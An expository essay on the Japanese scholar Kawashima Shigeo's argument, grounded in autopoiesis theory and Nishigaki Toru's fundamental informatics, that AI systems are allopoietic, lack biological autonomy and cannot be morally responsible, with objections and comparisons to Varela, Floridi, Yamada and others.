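# Kawashima Shigeo's argument that AI systems are not autonomous

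## Who is Kawashima, and what theory does he argue from?

Kawashima Shigeo (河島茂生), a Japanese scholar of media and information ethics, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are not autonomous in the way living things are. A living thing continually produces itself, whereas people build AI systems and set their purposes. He concludes that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility, and that the ethics of AI is ultimately the ethics of the people around them.

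Kawashima's premises come from theoretical biology and systems theory. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the central idea in the early 1970s. Nishigaki Toru (西垣通), an engineer by training who became a professor at the University of Tokyo, later built a theory of information on it. Kawashima, who earned his doctorate at the same university, applies that theory to AI.

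### Career and writings

Kawashima comes from Kakogawa, in Hyogo Prefecture, and studied policy management at Keio University before his doctorate, according to the publisher's leaflet for his book *生成AI社会* (2024) ("The generative AI society"). His 2010 doctoral thesis used systems theory to study what holds groups together on the internet. In *基礎情報学の射程* ("The range of fundamental informatics"), Nishigaki counts the thesis among the applications of his own theory. Kawashima has taught at Aoyama Gakuin since at least 2017, first at its women's junior college and by 2026 as a full professor at the university, according to *KAWASHIMA Shigeo*, NII's entry on him in a Japanese database of funded research. From 2017 to 2019 he led a project on the ethical problems of AI, robots and cyborgs.

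Kawashima set out the argument in 2016 in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, a paper about the "third boom" in AI, which deep learning set off. Two papers followed in 2019. In *Collective responsibility under AI network*, he opposed the "electronic person", a legal status for advanced robots raised in the European Parliament. In *"Human Orientation" in an AI society*, he examined a Japanese draft of principles for using AI and argued that people must answer for important decisions about other people.

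Kawashima published two books that same year. He wrote 『AI倫理』 ("AI ethics") with Nishigaki and edited 『AI時代の「自律性」』 ("'Autonomy' in the age of AI", October 2019). He also wrote the edited volume's introduction, on why autonomy needs questioning now. Nishida Yohei, not Kawashima, wrote the chapter that compares the autonomy of life with the autonomy of machines.

Kawashima's own comparison of humans and machines is in 『未来技術の倫理』 ("The ethics of future technologies", 2020). Its introduction, *求められる先端技術の倫理*, presents ethics as sustained thought about how to order a society, because nobody can now simply accept or refuse technology. The second chapter, *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* ("Between the sameness and the difference of humans and machines"), begins with the old wish to make artificial life, from the bronze automaton Talos of Greek myth to the golem, and then gives a table of what people and machines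 do and do not share. 『生成AI社会』 returns to the comparison after the arrival of generative AI, in a chapter on the essential differences between humans and machines.

### Cells and car factories

Maturana and Varela coined the word *autopoiesis* from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes that produced them". Koga Toru's lexicon entry *Autopoiesis* (Kyushu University, 2026) quotes this definition from their work.

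The definition is deliberately circular, as the example of a cell shows. Enzymes in the cell drive chemical reactions that produce new enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane, which holds everything close enough together for the reactions to continue. The rest of the cell thus produces the replacement for any part, including the membrane. Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, stresses that an autopoietic system's own operations determine its boundary, so no observer has to decide where the system stops.

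A car factory, by contrast, turns steel into cars, which do nothing to maintain the factory. Somebody else drew up its floor plan, and another firm supplies a new welding robot when one wears out. Such a system is *allopoietic* (*allo*, "other"). In Nishigaki's definition, an allopoietic machine makes something other than itself and is also made by something other than itself.

Self-regulation alone does not make a machine autopoietic. Koga gives the example of an air conditioner, which uses feedback to keep a room at a steady temperature, much as a body regulates its own. Factories and machine tools still made the air conditioner. To be autopoietic, it would have to generate its own components and structure as well as cool the room. This condition is demanding, but it doesn't require carbon or cells, and an artefact that met it would be autopoietic. The claim that machines are allopoietic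 is therefore about the machines that exist, and Kawashima words it that way in his 2020 chapter, where he says there is no example of a machine with autopoiesis.

In Koga's account of the original theory, a self-producing system simply goes on producing itself, and an observer reads any purpose into it. On this strict view, a cell has no goals of its own, and it differs from the factory because it was never for anything. This complicates the natural reading of Kawashima, which is that living things have their own purposes while machines have ours.

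### Disturbed but not instructed

An autopoietic system is also *organisationally closed*, meaning that each of its operations arises from its own earlier operations and feeds into later ones. Maturana and Varela therefore say that it has no inputs or outputs. The closure applies only to the system's organisation. Instructions cannot enter from outside, but matter and energy pass through freely, as when a cell takes in food and expels waste.

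Under what Maturana calls "structure determinism", any change in a system depends on how that system is built at the time. An outside event, called a *perturbation*, can trigger a change but doesn't determine which change it will be. Koga applies this to sight. In the usual account, light enters the eye, becomes an electrical signal, and ends up producing movement. In the autopoietic account, the eye, nerves and muscles form one network that keeps itself going, and light perturbs it. Nishigaki traces the idea to a disappointing experiment in which Maturana shone light into pigeons' eyes. He found no clear correlation between the light's wavelength and the pattern of activity in the retina, and the bird's nervous system seemed to respond according to its own past.

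Nishigaki gives the more everyday example of feeding a pet. A pet will probably eat its favourite food, but some days it may not, and the owner can only guess whether it is full, unwell or tired of the brand. Offering the food is a disturbance that usually leads the animal to eat. Over time, owner and pet will each adjust to the other's disturbances, a process Maturana calls *structural coupling*.

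Whether an animal appears closed depends on the point of view one describes it from. A physiologist can correctly describe vision as taking light as input, and that description works well for many purposes. The animal appears closed when one tries to describe it from its own point of view. The theorists in this tradition accept this and build on it, which is why they write so much about the observer.

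The tradition is now called *neocybernetics*. Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of the 1940s studied control by feedback and placed the observer outside the thing observed. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, proposed a "second-order" cybernetics that puts the observer inside the model, and Kawashima names him as the founder of the tradition. Two American scholars, Bruce Clarke and Mark Hansen, introduced the newer name. According to Hashimoto, they chose it to suggest that nothing has yet superseded second-order cybernetics and autopoiesis.

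The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis to society, which he described as a closed system of communications that produce further communications. In his view, human minds are separate closed systems that society depends on but does not contain.

Kawashima draws on Nishigaki's version of autopoiesis, which follows Maturana in including the observer. Others in Japan leave the observer out. Hashimoto contrasts Nishigaki with the philosopher Kawamoto Hideo, who translated Maturana and Varela's book and developed autopoiesis as an account of systems that bring themselves into being by operating, whether or not anyone observes them.

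### Information for a living thing

Nishigaki began building *fundamental informatics* (基礎情報学) in the early 2000s out of exasperation with the word "information", which he found that even good graduate students in the field could not define. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how efficiently a channel carries symbols and leaves out their meaning. Nishigaki thought the trouble started when people used that engineering concept to explain how human beings understand one another. Kawashima takes up this complaint in his 2020 chapter. He argues that because the same word covered both Shannon's quantity and whatever matters to an animal's survival, people could easily see organisms and computers as the same kind of thing, a device that converts information.

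Nishigaki's remedy is to define information as whatever gives rise to meaning for a living thing. He equates meaning with value. When an organism's action turns out to serve it, that choice joins the stock of meanings it draws on the next time it acts. He then distinguishes three kinds of information, which are easiest to follow through a single example.

When someone reads a novel, patterns of firing spread through the brain, memory shifts a little, and the reader forms an impression that no one else will have in quite the same way. This inner change is *life information*. When the reader puts the impression into words, even if only in thought, the result is *social information*, a description in symbols that other people share. If the reader then emails that description to a friend, the mail software handles it as *mechanical information*, encoding and moving the characters by rules unrelated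 to their meaning. This category is far older than computers, since a scribe copying a text letter by letter also handled mechanical information.

All mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information, because the symbols in the email came from someone's experience and can affect the friend's. Nishigaki says it is a plain misunderstanding to think that what travels over the internet has no living meaning for people. He anticipated something like generative AI, writing of software "agents" that would transform and multiply symbols by given rules and so present people with entirely new meanings. The theory is about who finds meaning in the output, so good output from a machine doesn't contradict it.

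Nishigaki defines meaning as value for a living thing, which limits what his theory can prove. Meaning belongs only to living things by definition, so no test score could show a computer grasping meaning in this sense. A critic who thinks of meaning as correct use, or as reference to the world, will want a reason to adopt Nishigaki's definition.

### How a free employee can look like a component

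Nishigaki has to explain how people seem to come away from meetings informed if minds are closed and nothing passes from one to another. He proposes the *hierarchical autonomous communication system*, a closed system whose components are communications. An observer can place one such system above or below another.

Nishigaki's example is a company meeting. Each employee's mind is a closed system that can think anything, and the company is another closed system, in which one remark leads to the next. Employee A says something relevant, B agrees or objects, and the company's communication continues. Nishigaki treats this continuation as the "transmission" of information from A to B, though he calls it a pseudo-transmission because nobody can check that B understood what A meant. If A says something irrelevant, the others let it drop and the transmission fails. An employee who does this at every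 meeting will eventually be out of the company.

Seen from the company's level, the employees work under constraint, almost like parts with a function. The employees themselves mostly do not notice the constraint, which is just the setting they work in. Hashimoto gives Nishigaki's conditions for saying that such a hierarchy exists. An observer who looks back and forth between the higher and lower systems must find each time that both run by their own operations. The lower system must also seem to serve the higher one when viewed from above, and this restriction must disappear from view when the observer looks at the lower system again.

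Whether a person is governed from outside thus depends partly on the observer's viewpoint. An observer who shifts attention from the company to the employee can find an autonomous system. The conditions do not allow the same for a computer, because if Nishigaki is right about machines, an observer who turns to the payroll program finds only more rules that somebody else wrote. The scheme lets a company count as autonomous while its computers do not, and in 2016 Kawashima likewise set AI apart from both human beings and legal persons, such as companies.

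### "Heteronomous" and "allopoietic"

Nishigaki summarizes his view of machines in a one-page English text, *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is roughly "heart" or "mind"). He holds that all organisms have biological autonomy, because their behaviour follows rules they determine by reference to themselves. No outsider can therefore predict it exactly, even in principle. Machines are *heteronomous*, meaning that they act "only as directed or programmed". Some AI programs are so complex and opaque that they become "pseudo-autonomous", but Nishigaki does not think this gives them free will or makes them accountable.

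Nishigaki argues that machine learning does not erase the line between machines and organisms, even though a learning program alters its own rules. People fix both the starting rules and the rules for changing them, so anyone with the full record of past inputs could in principle recompute what the machine will do next. In an organism, as Yamamoto explains in *Book Review: Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, the way the rules change is itself changing, and no outsider can follow it. Engineers often rerun programs from their records, but nobody can return an animal to an earlier state, so the claim about organisms rests on the theory of closure, not on experiment.

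"Heteronomous" is Nishigaki's word. Kawashima uses "autopoietic" and "allopoietic" in the English abstracts of his papers. He calls AI systems "allopoietic machines" that must produce outputs to suit purposes humans have set, and says an electronic person would be "not an autopoietic system". The table in his 2020 chapter applies the word "autonomy" to both people and machines, but with a qualification, because it means something different in each.

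"Allopoietic" describes where a system's parts come from, while "heteronomous" describes where its rules come from, and the difference affects Kawashima's argument. Nishigaki reports that Varela defined a broad class of autonomous systems and treated autopoietic systems, whose processes produce their own components, as one kind within it. An AI system that does not produce itself could therefore still be autonomous in Varela's broader sense. To rule that out, Kawashima needs his other premise, that people set the system's purposes.

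## Why does he say that AI is not autonomous in the way living things are?

Kawashima's 2020 chapter, *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま*, has a table of seven traits, five of which machines share with people without qualification. In the table, a circle means that a trait is present, a triangle that it is present in a qualified sense, and a cross that it is absent.

| Trait | Humans | Machines | Kawashima's machine example |
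|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | ○ | ○ | Computer |
| Homeostasis | ○ | ○ | Refrigerator, air conditioner |
| Self-replication | ○ | ○ | Mirroring and backup on a computer |
| Learning | ○ | ○ | Spam filter |
| Working of neurons | ○ | ○ | Neural network |
| Autonomy | △ | △ | None given |
| Autopoiesis | ○ | × | None exists |

### What people and machines share

People and machines appear to share the five traits only when one looks at information and leaves aside matter and energy. The likeness is easiest to see in logical inference, because the designers of the first computers started from the idea that changes in patterns of 0s and 1s could express any logical thought.

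Homeostasis means keeping a quantity steady. A human body stays near 36 degrees whether the air is at 0 degrees or 40, and the air conditioner gets its circle because it does the same for a room. William Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, built a device of four linked boxes that returned to equilibrium when someone disturbed it. He described the device as "living" and called its way of closing the gap to a target value "thinking". Kawashima points out that by this usage, today's refrigerators are alive and think. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", likewise wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat has beliefs.

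An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation steady. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) criticise scholars who interpret autopoiesis through Ashby's framework, because the two frameworks start from different and often incompatible assumptions.

The circle for self-replication reflects a looser standard. A cell copies its DNA when it divides, and a computer copies digital information when it makes a backup. But the backup copies only a pattern onto a disk made in a factory, whereas the dividing cell also makes the membrane and enzymes that the new cell will need. Self-production can also occur without offspring, as in a sterile mule, whose body rebuilds itself every day.

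Kawashima starts from a modest definition of learning as remembering what a teacher said and giving the right answer. By that definition, a program that sees thousands of pictures labelled "dog" and then recognises a new dog has learned. A spam filter has learned too, so anyone who thinks learning is what makes something human would have to count the filter as human. The last shared trait goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that weights its inputs, adds them up and outputs 0 or 1. Engineers later stacked such units in many layers, which led to deep learning.

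These comparisons are a good argument against defining a person by information processing alone. They are weaker evidence that autopoiesis is what separates people from machines, because Kawashima defines the shared traits in minimal terms. A definition of learning that included curiosity or the ability to question the teacher might separate a child from a spam filter without referring to autopoiesis.

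### The two triangles

Kawashima distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A machine has *machine autonomy* when it operates without moment-to-moment human direction, but for purposes that people set. A living thing has *biological autonomy* because it generates its own rules as it produces itself.

He treats machine autonomy as real. In the fourth chapter of the same book, *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体*, he writes that individual programs have only machine autonomy and that its level is sometimes low, which implies that it can also be high. In *Organizing the Concept of Agents Based on Multiple Levels of Observation*, presented at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025, Kawashima (2025) accepted that many kinds of entity may count as agents but insisted that they do not all have the same characteristics.

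His denial is therefore narrower than the statement "AI is not autonomous" suggests. Put together from the 2020 table and the abstract of Kawashima's 2016 paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a system that produces itself has biological autonomy.
2. People produce AI systems, and these systems must give outputs that suit purposes people have set.
3. AI systems therefore do not produce themselves.
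4. AI systems therefore lack biological autonomy, however much machine autonomy they have.

The reasoning is valid, but the opening premise is close to a definition, so it is hard to refute, though a critic can easily choose not to adopt it. The importance of the conclusion depends on whether biological autonomy is the kind we care about when we ask if something acts for itself.

### An agent that writes its own code

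The AI systems of 2016 mostly sorted, recognised and predicted. In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, a report for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, Matsushita (2026) describes a shift since then from AI that people use to AI that they entrust with tasks. A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent plans, uses outside tools and works through many steps, such as sorting email, searching the web and completing a purchase. The person sees only the result.

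Suppose a company asks such an agent to cut its bill for rented servers. The agent first sets a subgoal of finding idle machines and writes a script to list them. It detects that the script missed one region, so it rewrites the script and then shuts down the idle machines. Nobody told it to take these steps. By Kawashima's criterion, the agent has a high degree of machine autonomy but no biological autonomy, because its subgoals are means to an end that the company set. Writing the script doesn't give it biological autonomy either, because the script is a product of the agent and not a part of it, as a car is a product of the factory.

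The verdict is less clear if the agent rewrites the software that runs it, such as the program that stores its notes and gives it access to tools. The agent is then producing one of its own components, and if the new version writes the next one, there is a small loop like the kind found in a cell. People still supply the trained model, the chips and the electricity, but relying on outside supplies can't by itself disqualify the agent, because a cell also needs food that it did not make. However, a cell turns that food into the parts that process it, while the agent remakes only a thin layer of software. Kawashima's table marks autopoiesis with either a circle or a cross and has nothing in between, so it isn't clear how he would mark a system that produced a tenth of itself.

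For differences among machines one has to look elsewhere. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three levels of autonomy, each of which adds functions to the one below:

- A *reactive* system can perceive, remember, describe a situation and move, but nothing ties these abilities together.
- A *weakly autonomous* system also weighs what it perceives against what it remembers, and so chooses sensible means to a goal that somebody else gave it.
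- A *strongly autonomous* system can also rebuild its own functions, including the standards by which it judges, and so can set and revise its goals.

The agent with the server bill is weakly autonomous on this scale. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Yamada argues that this alone does not produce strong autonomy, because human designers usually fix in advance what earns the reward. Some methods infer a reward from behaviour, but engineers typically use them to estimate human values, which is different from a system reconsidering its own.

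Yamada and Kawashima agree about most present systems, but they would change their minds for different reasons. Yamada would consider a robot that revised its own values strongly autonomous even if a factory had made every part of it, while Kawashima would still call it allopoietic. A bacterium, by contrast, produces itself and so has biological autonomy, but it cannot describe its situation in words or reconsider its goals. People do both, so it is easy to assume that the two abilities go together.

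### Does a system have to make its own matter?

The objections to Kawashima's criterion are general and were not aimed at him. One comes from his own tradition. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela counted any organisationally closed system that forms a recognisable unit as autonomous in a broad sense, whether or not it produces physical components. He thought that the nervous system and the immune system qualified. If he was right, a machine might be autonomous without building its own chips.

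The philosopher David Roden uses a similarly broad notion, which he calls functional autonomy. Nemura Naomi (2023) explains in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた〈倫理〉* that Roden thinks a functionally autonomous assemblage has agency whether or not it represents itself or its form of life.

Kawashima's best reply is that present AI systems fail the wider test as well. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the enactive theory of agency, which descends from Varela's work, to large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. In this theory, an agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interaction with the world. They described ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" and concluded that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. The model's activity does not create it or even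 directly affect it, since an ordinary conversation leaves the trained model unchanged.

This supports Kawashima's conclusion on weaker assumptions than his own, but it also makes the conclusion depend on how engineers build a system. An agent that runs for days, keeps notes and decides when to contact people is a more lasting source of interaction than a chatbot that only responds to messages. Newer agents come closest to meeting this third condition, on which Barandiaran and Almendros had already hedged.

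Kawashima also can't require self-production to be physical, because he follows Luhmann in treating societies as systems of communications that produce themselves. A critic may then ask why an AI agent's outputs don't also form a self-producing system when each one becomes the input for the agent's next step.

The chapter on society and technology suggests an answer. Kawashima argues that communication involves meaning, and that the meaning of a message passing through machines stays latent until a person interprets it. A chain of outputs with no human reader is therefore not a chain of communications. This answer is consistent, but it relies on Nishigaki's definition of meaning as value for a living thing. Someone who rejects that definition has no reason to treat a chain of machine outputs differently from a chain of communications.

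### Did anyone set our purposes?

People did not choose all their purposes either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and parents and schools gave us much of the rest. If a purpose is heteronomous because it came from outside the system, human beings seem to be heteronomous too.

Evolution is the easier half to answer. Natural selection has no intentions, so hunger does not serve someone else's plan the way a spam filter serves its owner's.

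Upbringing is a harder case for Kawashima, because parents do have plans for their children. He can answer that outside events disturb a living system without instructing it. A parent can praise and scold but cannot reach into a child's brain and set the strength of a connection, and two children may respond to the same scolding in opposite ways. When developers train a neural network, by contrast, an algorithm calculates how much each numerical weight contributed to an error and changes that weight directly. The methods do differ, but developers still do not fully control the result. They choose the training procedure and then have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

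The premise about purposes is also weakened if, as the Kyushu University lexicon holds, observers merely read purposes into living things. Kawashima could then say only that people made machines for a purpose and that nobody made living things for one.

Dairy cows are an exception even to this version. Farmers have bred them over many generations, and a cow on a modern farm exists because somebody wanted the milk. She still digests, heals and replaces her own cells, so she has biological autonomy by Kawashima's criterion. An animal can therefore serve a purpose that people set and still be autonomous, so the argument has to depend on self-production. Things can also go well or badly for the cow whatever the farmer wants, whereas an AI agent that fails to cut the server bill does not starve. Kawashima would do better to base his case on this difference than on who set the purpose.

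### The cashier and the till

Kawashima's own work gives grounds for another objection. In the chapter on society and technology, he considers a convenience-store cashier. The shop can replace the cashier with another person or a machine, and nothing important changes as long as customers can pay. In relation to a social system, he writes, humans and machines are both allopoietic, because they merely provide the material it runs on. The chapter's title calls the human being an autonomous and heteronomous "double".

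If the cashier is autopoietic from one viewpoint and allopoietic from another, "AI systems are allopoietic" might also be just a viewpoint. Kawashima replies that the cashier can be described both ways, while the till can only be described as allopoietic. His 2017 conference paper, *Distinction and Intersection of Mental Dimension / Social Dimension*, moves the observer's viewpoint between society and the individual mind. He argues that AI has entered society but not the mind, which still operates as an autopoietic system. An observer who overlooks this will treat people as equivalent to machines.

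That last point is a good moral reason for taking up the individual's viewpoint, but it isn't evidence about what an observer would find inside a machine. An observer can check a cell for a membrane and the chemistry that renews it, but has no such check for a mind. Yamada responds to the same limitation differently. Because nobody can see from outside whether another being thinks, Yamada judges autonomy from a "second-person perspective", by whether the being behaves coherently enough for others to deal with it as a social partner. Kawashima could answer that we know more about an AI agent than its behaviour, since we know who built it and how. His verdict would then depend on the system's history rather than on the observer, which is probably easier for him to defend.

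Others would stop looking for autonomy inside the individual system. Ekbia (2015), in *Heteronomous humans and autonomous agents*, sees a tension between designers' desire for AI systems complex enough to start actions on their own and their desire for systems simple enough for people to understand and control. He traces this tension to a "substantivist" view and proposes a relational view instead.

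Kawashima discusses the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs, each protecting its own funds, set off one another's sales and the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes. Each program was allopoietic, and an observer who examined them one by one would have missed the autonomy that, in Kawashima's account, their interaction took on. He holds that this autonomy belongs to the social system, and that people could not respond in time.

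### Robots that form their own symbols

Kawashima's claim is about existing machines, so better machines could overturn it. The roboticist Taniguchi Tadahiro has worked for two decades on a theory close to Nishigaki's. As a doctoral student in Kyoto in the early 2000s, he began studying how a machine's symbols can acquire meaning. He decided that symbols had to emerge from an agent's experience with its own body and its dealings with others, whereas the usual approach was to attach ready-made symbols to things in the world. He used robots to study how symbols emerge. He drew on Maturana and Varela, and felt an immediate kinship with Nishigaki's book when he came across it. Nishigaki later encouraged him to write his own book on whether people can create robots that communicate.

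A robot that forms its own categories and settles on signs for them with its partners has generated some of the rules it follows. This weakens the objection that machines follow only other people's rules. But the robot still does not produce itself, because its arms and processors come from a factory. Taniguchi also does not present the theory as proof that robots grasp meaning. In his afterword to *ロボットと人との共存*, a joint volume with scholars of fundamental informatics, he regrets that people have taken a theory of what meaning is for humans as a theory for AI and robots. The contributors argued for more than a year and still had not agreed on basic concepts such as "system" and "embodiment" when the book went to press.

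Artificial life challenges Kawashima's argument more directly, because its builders can aim at self-production. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that standard AI systems cannot be autopoietic and tries to describe one that is minimally so. He is arguing against the view that AI cannot be conscious because it is not autopoietic, but a working example would count equally against the cross in Kawashima's table. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks that "biodigital agents", which would seek out energy and reproduce themselves, could arise by design or by accident, even with intelligence well below superhuman levels.

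Kawashima could accept such a machine as autonomous without giving up his theory. Systems that exist only in software are more difficult cases. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which a simulated catalyst turns particles into links, which join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Links occasionally decay, and new ones fill the gaps. The chain maintains itself within the model, but the model is a program that three people wrote, running on an ordinary computer. One may object that a simulated membrane is not a real membrane. Kawashima would need some further reason to reject a system that produced itself out of code, because he accepts that a society can produce itself out of communications.

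## Can an AI system be morally responsible?

Kawashima Shigeo argued in 2016 that an AI system cannot be morally responsible because it lacks biological autonomy. He concluded that AI systems do not meet the requirements for attributing responsibility because they are allopoietic, and that the ethics of AI "simply reduce to ethics on the human level".

On Kawashima's view, AI still raises ethical questions, but they are all about what some person or group should do. If a recruitment program rejects too many women, for example, one can ask how its makers should have built it and whether the employer should have used it, but there is no further question about how the program should have behaved.

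### A missed tumour

Nishigaki gives the example of an AI system that makes a wrong medical diagnosis, for which somebody has to take responsibility. He rules out the system because he thinks it has no free will. Kawashima's 2019 paper on collective responsibility offers a way to choose among the people who remain.

Suppose an AI system reports nothing unusual on a chest scan, and the patient's tumour goes untreated for a year. The developer is at fault if it knew that the system did badly on scans from older machines and kept quiet, and the doctor is at fault if they ignored a warning on the screen. Kawashima holds that a particular person or organisation should bear the responsibility when they are clearly at fault. He says this has been the custom since the modern era began and would be hard to change. It also discourages deliberate wrongdoing and carelessness, and gives developers a reason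 to keep improving the technology. Matsushita describes the danger that people who leave decisions to an AI agent will come to feel that the agent acted and they did not.

In other cases nobody is clearly at fault. Perhaps the scanner received a software update, the hospital's archive began to compress images differently, and the diagnostic system learned from the altered images. Each supplier did what it had promised, but the combination of changes caused the error. Kawashima expects such cases as AI systems increasingly work together. In his chapter on society and technology, he adds that nobody can survey the whole of networked computing, and that even a giant IT company acting alone could not stop the general direction of the technology.

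For these cases he proposes *collective responsibility*, in which a group compensates the victim although no member is individually to blame. For example, developers and hospitals could pay into a fund that compensates patients. The risk of liability would then not discourage people from developing or using AI. A developer who hid a defect, however, should take the blame and pay compensation.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a different solution to the same problem, in which the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" liable for damage they caused. Kawashima objects that giving personality to something that is not an autopoietic system does not match the facts and causes ethical problems. He also thinks the status is unnecessary, because collective responsibility can do the same job. This second objection is stronger, since it does not depend on any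 theory of life. Any compensation would come from money that people had given the robot, so in practice an electronic person would be a compensation fund in the robot's name.

Better records might reduce the number of cases in which harm can't be attributed to anyone. Matsushita discusses tamper-proof digital credentials that would show which person authorised an AI agent and which other agents it passed work to. These ideas are at an early stage, and knowing who delegated a task does not always reveal whose mistake caused the harm.

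### Who must answer for a decision

In his other 2019 paper, Kawashima argues that human beings must bear the ethical responsibility for decisions that affect people's lives and must not pass it on to a machine. He says the person affected is a unique combination of autopoietic systems, so those who answer for the decision should be human too. This is more a statement of respect than an argument, because he doesn't explain why only beings of the same kind can answer to each other. He also wants fairness to include protecting people from social exclusion. Nishigaki sees a similar danger in programs that score individuals by their education or medical history.

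In the hospital, the requirement means that a doctor has to answer for the diagnosis. But a doctor who must approve hundreds of reports a day may only have time to click "accept". Matsushita cites the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for situations like this, in which a person formally takes responsibility but has little chance to intervene. Kawashima's requirement helps the patient only if the hospital gives the doctor enough time and authority to disagree with the system; otherwise, it mainly lets the developer blame the doctor.

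The law also places responsibility on people and organisations. In April 2026, Matsushita reported that no jurisdiction recognised AI agents as legal persons. Existing rules on product liability, negligence and agency attribute what AI agents do to a human being or a company. The European Parliament resolved in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

A company might want its AI system to be held responsible so that the company itself is not. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot had promised a passenger a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. It is harder to divide legal responsibility among the developer of the underlying model, the company that builds an agent from it, and the business or person that uses the agent.

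This agreement with Kawashima is weak evidence for his theory. Legislators give companies legal personality because it is useful, and they could do the same for AI systems without any view about what makes something alive.

### Why would a responsible being have to produce itself?

Kawashima infers that AI systems are not morally responsible from the claim that they are allopoietic, meaning that they do not produce themselves. This inference is valid if self-production is necessary for responsibility, a premise that needs its own defence. Self-production is not sufficient for responsibility, since bacteria produce themselves and nobody holds them morally responsible for an infection, but Kawashima's argument does not require it to be sufficient.

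Nishigaki's text suggests an argument based on free will, which he ties to the idea that organisms make their own rules and so cannot be predicted exactly. But responsibility does not seem to depend on unpredictability, since we give an honest friend credit for returning a lost wallet even when we were almost certain she would. More plausibly, responsibility goes back to whoever set the rules. Yet a soldier who carries out a criminal order serves someone else's purpose and is still responsible, because he understood the order and could have refused.

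Kawashima could instead start from what blame is for. We blame people partly so that they will feel it and change, which makes sense only for a being that has something to lose. Living things do, because they must keep producing themselves or die, though a bacterium still could not be blamed because it cannot understand an accusation. A present-day AI system can produce an apology but has nothing to lose. This is probably the best defence of the premise, although it makes self-production important only because it gives a being something to lose. A critic could accept it and still think that a machine might come to have something to lose in another way.

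The political philosopher Matsumoto Masakazu used a test of responsibility that does not involve self-production. According to Usami Makoto's final report on a Japanese research project about AI and autonomy (2025), Matsumoto asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon fired on the wrong target. He required, roughly, that a responsible agent have controlled what happened, have known what it was doing, and be a suitable object of blame. He argued that there can be a "responsibility gap", where an act has no responsible agent, and suggested that institutions might fill it.

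Kawashima's remedy, collective responsibility, is similar, so one can argue for it without the theory of autopoiesis. A future machine that met all three of Matsumoto's conditions but did not produce itself would be responsible by Matsumoto's test but not by Kawashima's.

### Why companies but not machines?

Courts fine companies and the public blames them, although a company has no body and feels no remorse. Kawashima can explain this through Luhmann's view that social systems are autopoietic, meaning that they produce themselves. A company does this because each decision leads to further ones, while an AI system does not. He can therefore use autopoiesis as a single criterion for moral responsibility that includes companies and excludes AI systems.

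The rule also includes things that nobody would hold responsible. In the chapter on society and technology, Kawashima counts a deflationary spiral as a social system, because falling prices and falling profits keep producing each other. He gives online pile-ons as another example, in which people's posts and the technology that carries them work together. A company can be sued, unlike a deflationary spiral, because the law gives it a name, property and officers who answer for it. Legislators could give a robot a name and property too, which is close to what the European Parliament considered.

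Kawashima could reply that a company's officers understand an accusation and can change what the company does, whereas on his account a message has no actual meaning inside a machine until a person interprets it. If a person has to interpret the accusation for the machine, we may as well address that person. This reply separates companies from machines, but it relies more on the people inside the company than on the company's self-production. It also becomes less convincing as companies leave more decisions to AI agents.

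### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They wanted to avoid the old objection that a machine following moral rules only appears to be moral. Nemura Naomi, in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where is robot ethics heading?"), illustrates the objection with a person who looks up the answer to every moral question in a table. The answers may be right even if the person has no moral judgment.

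Floridi and Sanders defined an agent by three abilities:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent with these abilities is a moral agent if it can do moral good or harm. Whether a system has them depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer uses to describe it. The hospital's diagnostic system only follows fixed rules when described by the arithmetic in its chips. When described by its scans and reports, it responds to each scan, might run its own checks overnight, and changes its rules as it learns from confirmed cases. It would then count as a moral agent, since a wrong report can harm a patient.

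Floridi does not conclude that such a system is morally responsible. As Nemura explains, he compares it to a search-and-rescue dog. The dog thinks it is playing a game, so it bears no moral responsibility for saving a life. But the dog plays a main part in something that matters morally, so Floridi calls it *accountable*, as a source of good or bad results.

Some of the disagreement with Kawashima is thus about what words mean. Nemura translates "accountable" as answerable for results, while Nishigaki, who translated Floridi's essay into Japanese, translates it as able or obliged to explain. A dog can be accountable in Nemura's sense but not in Nishigaki's. Kawashima could accept that the diagnostic system is the source of a bad result and that engineers should correct it, and still deny that the system deserves blame.

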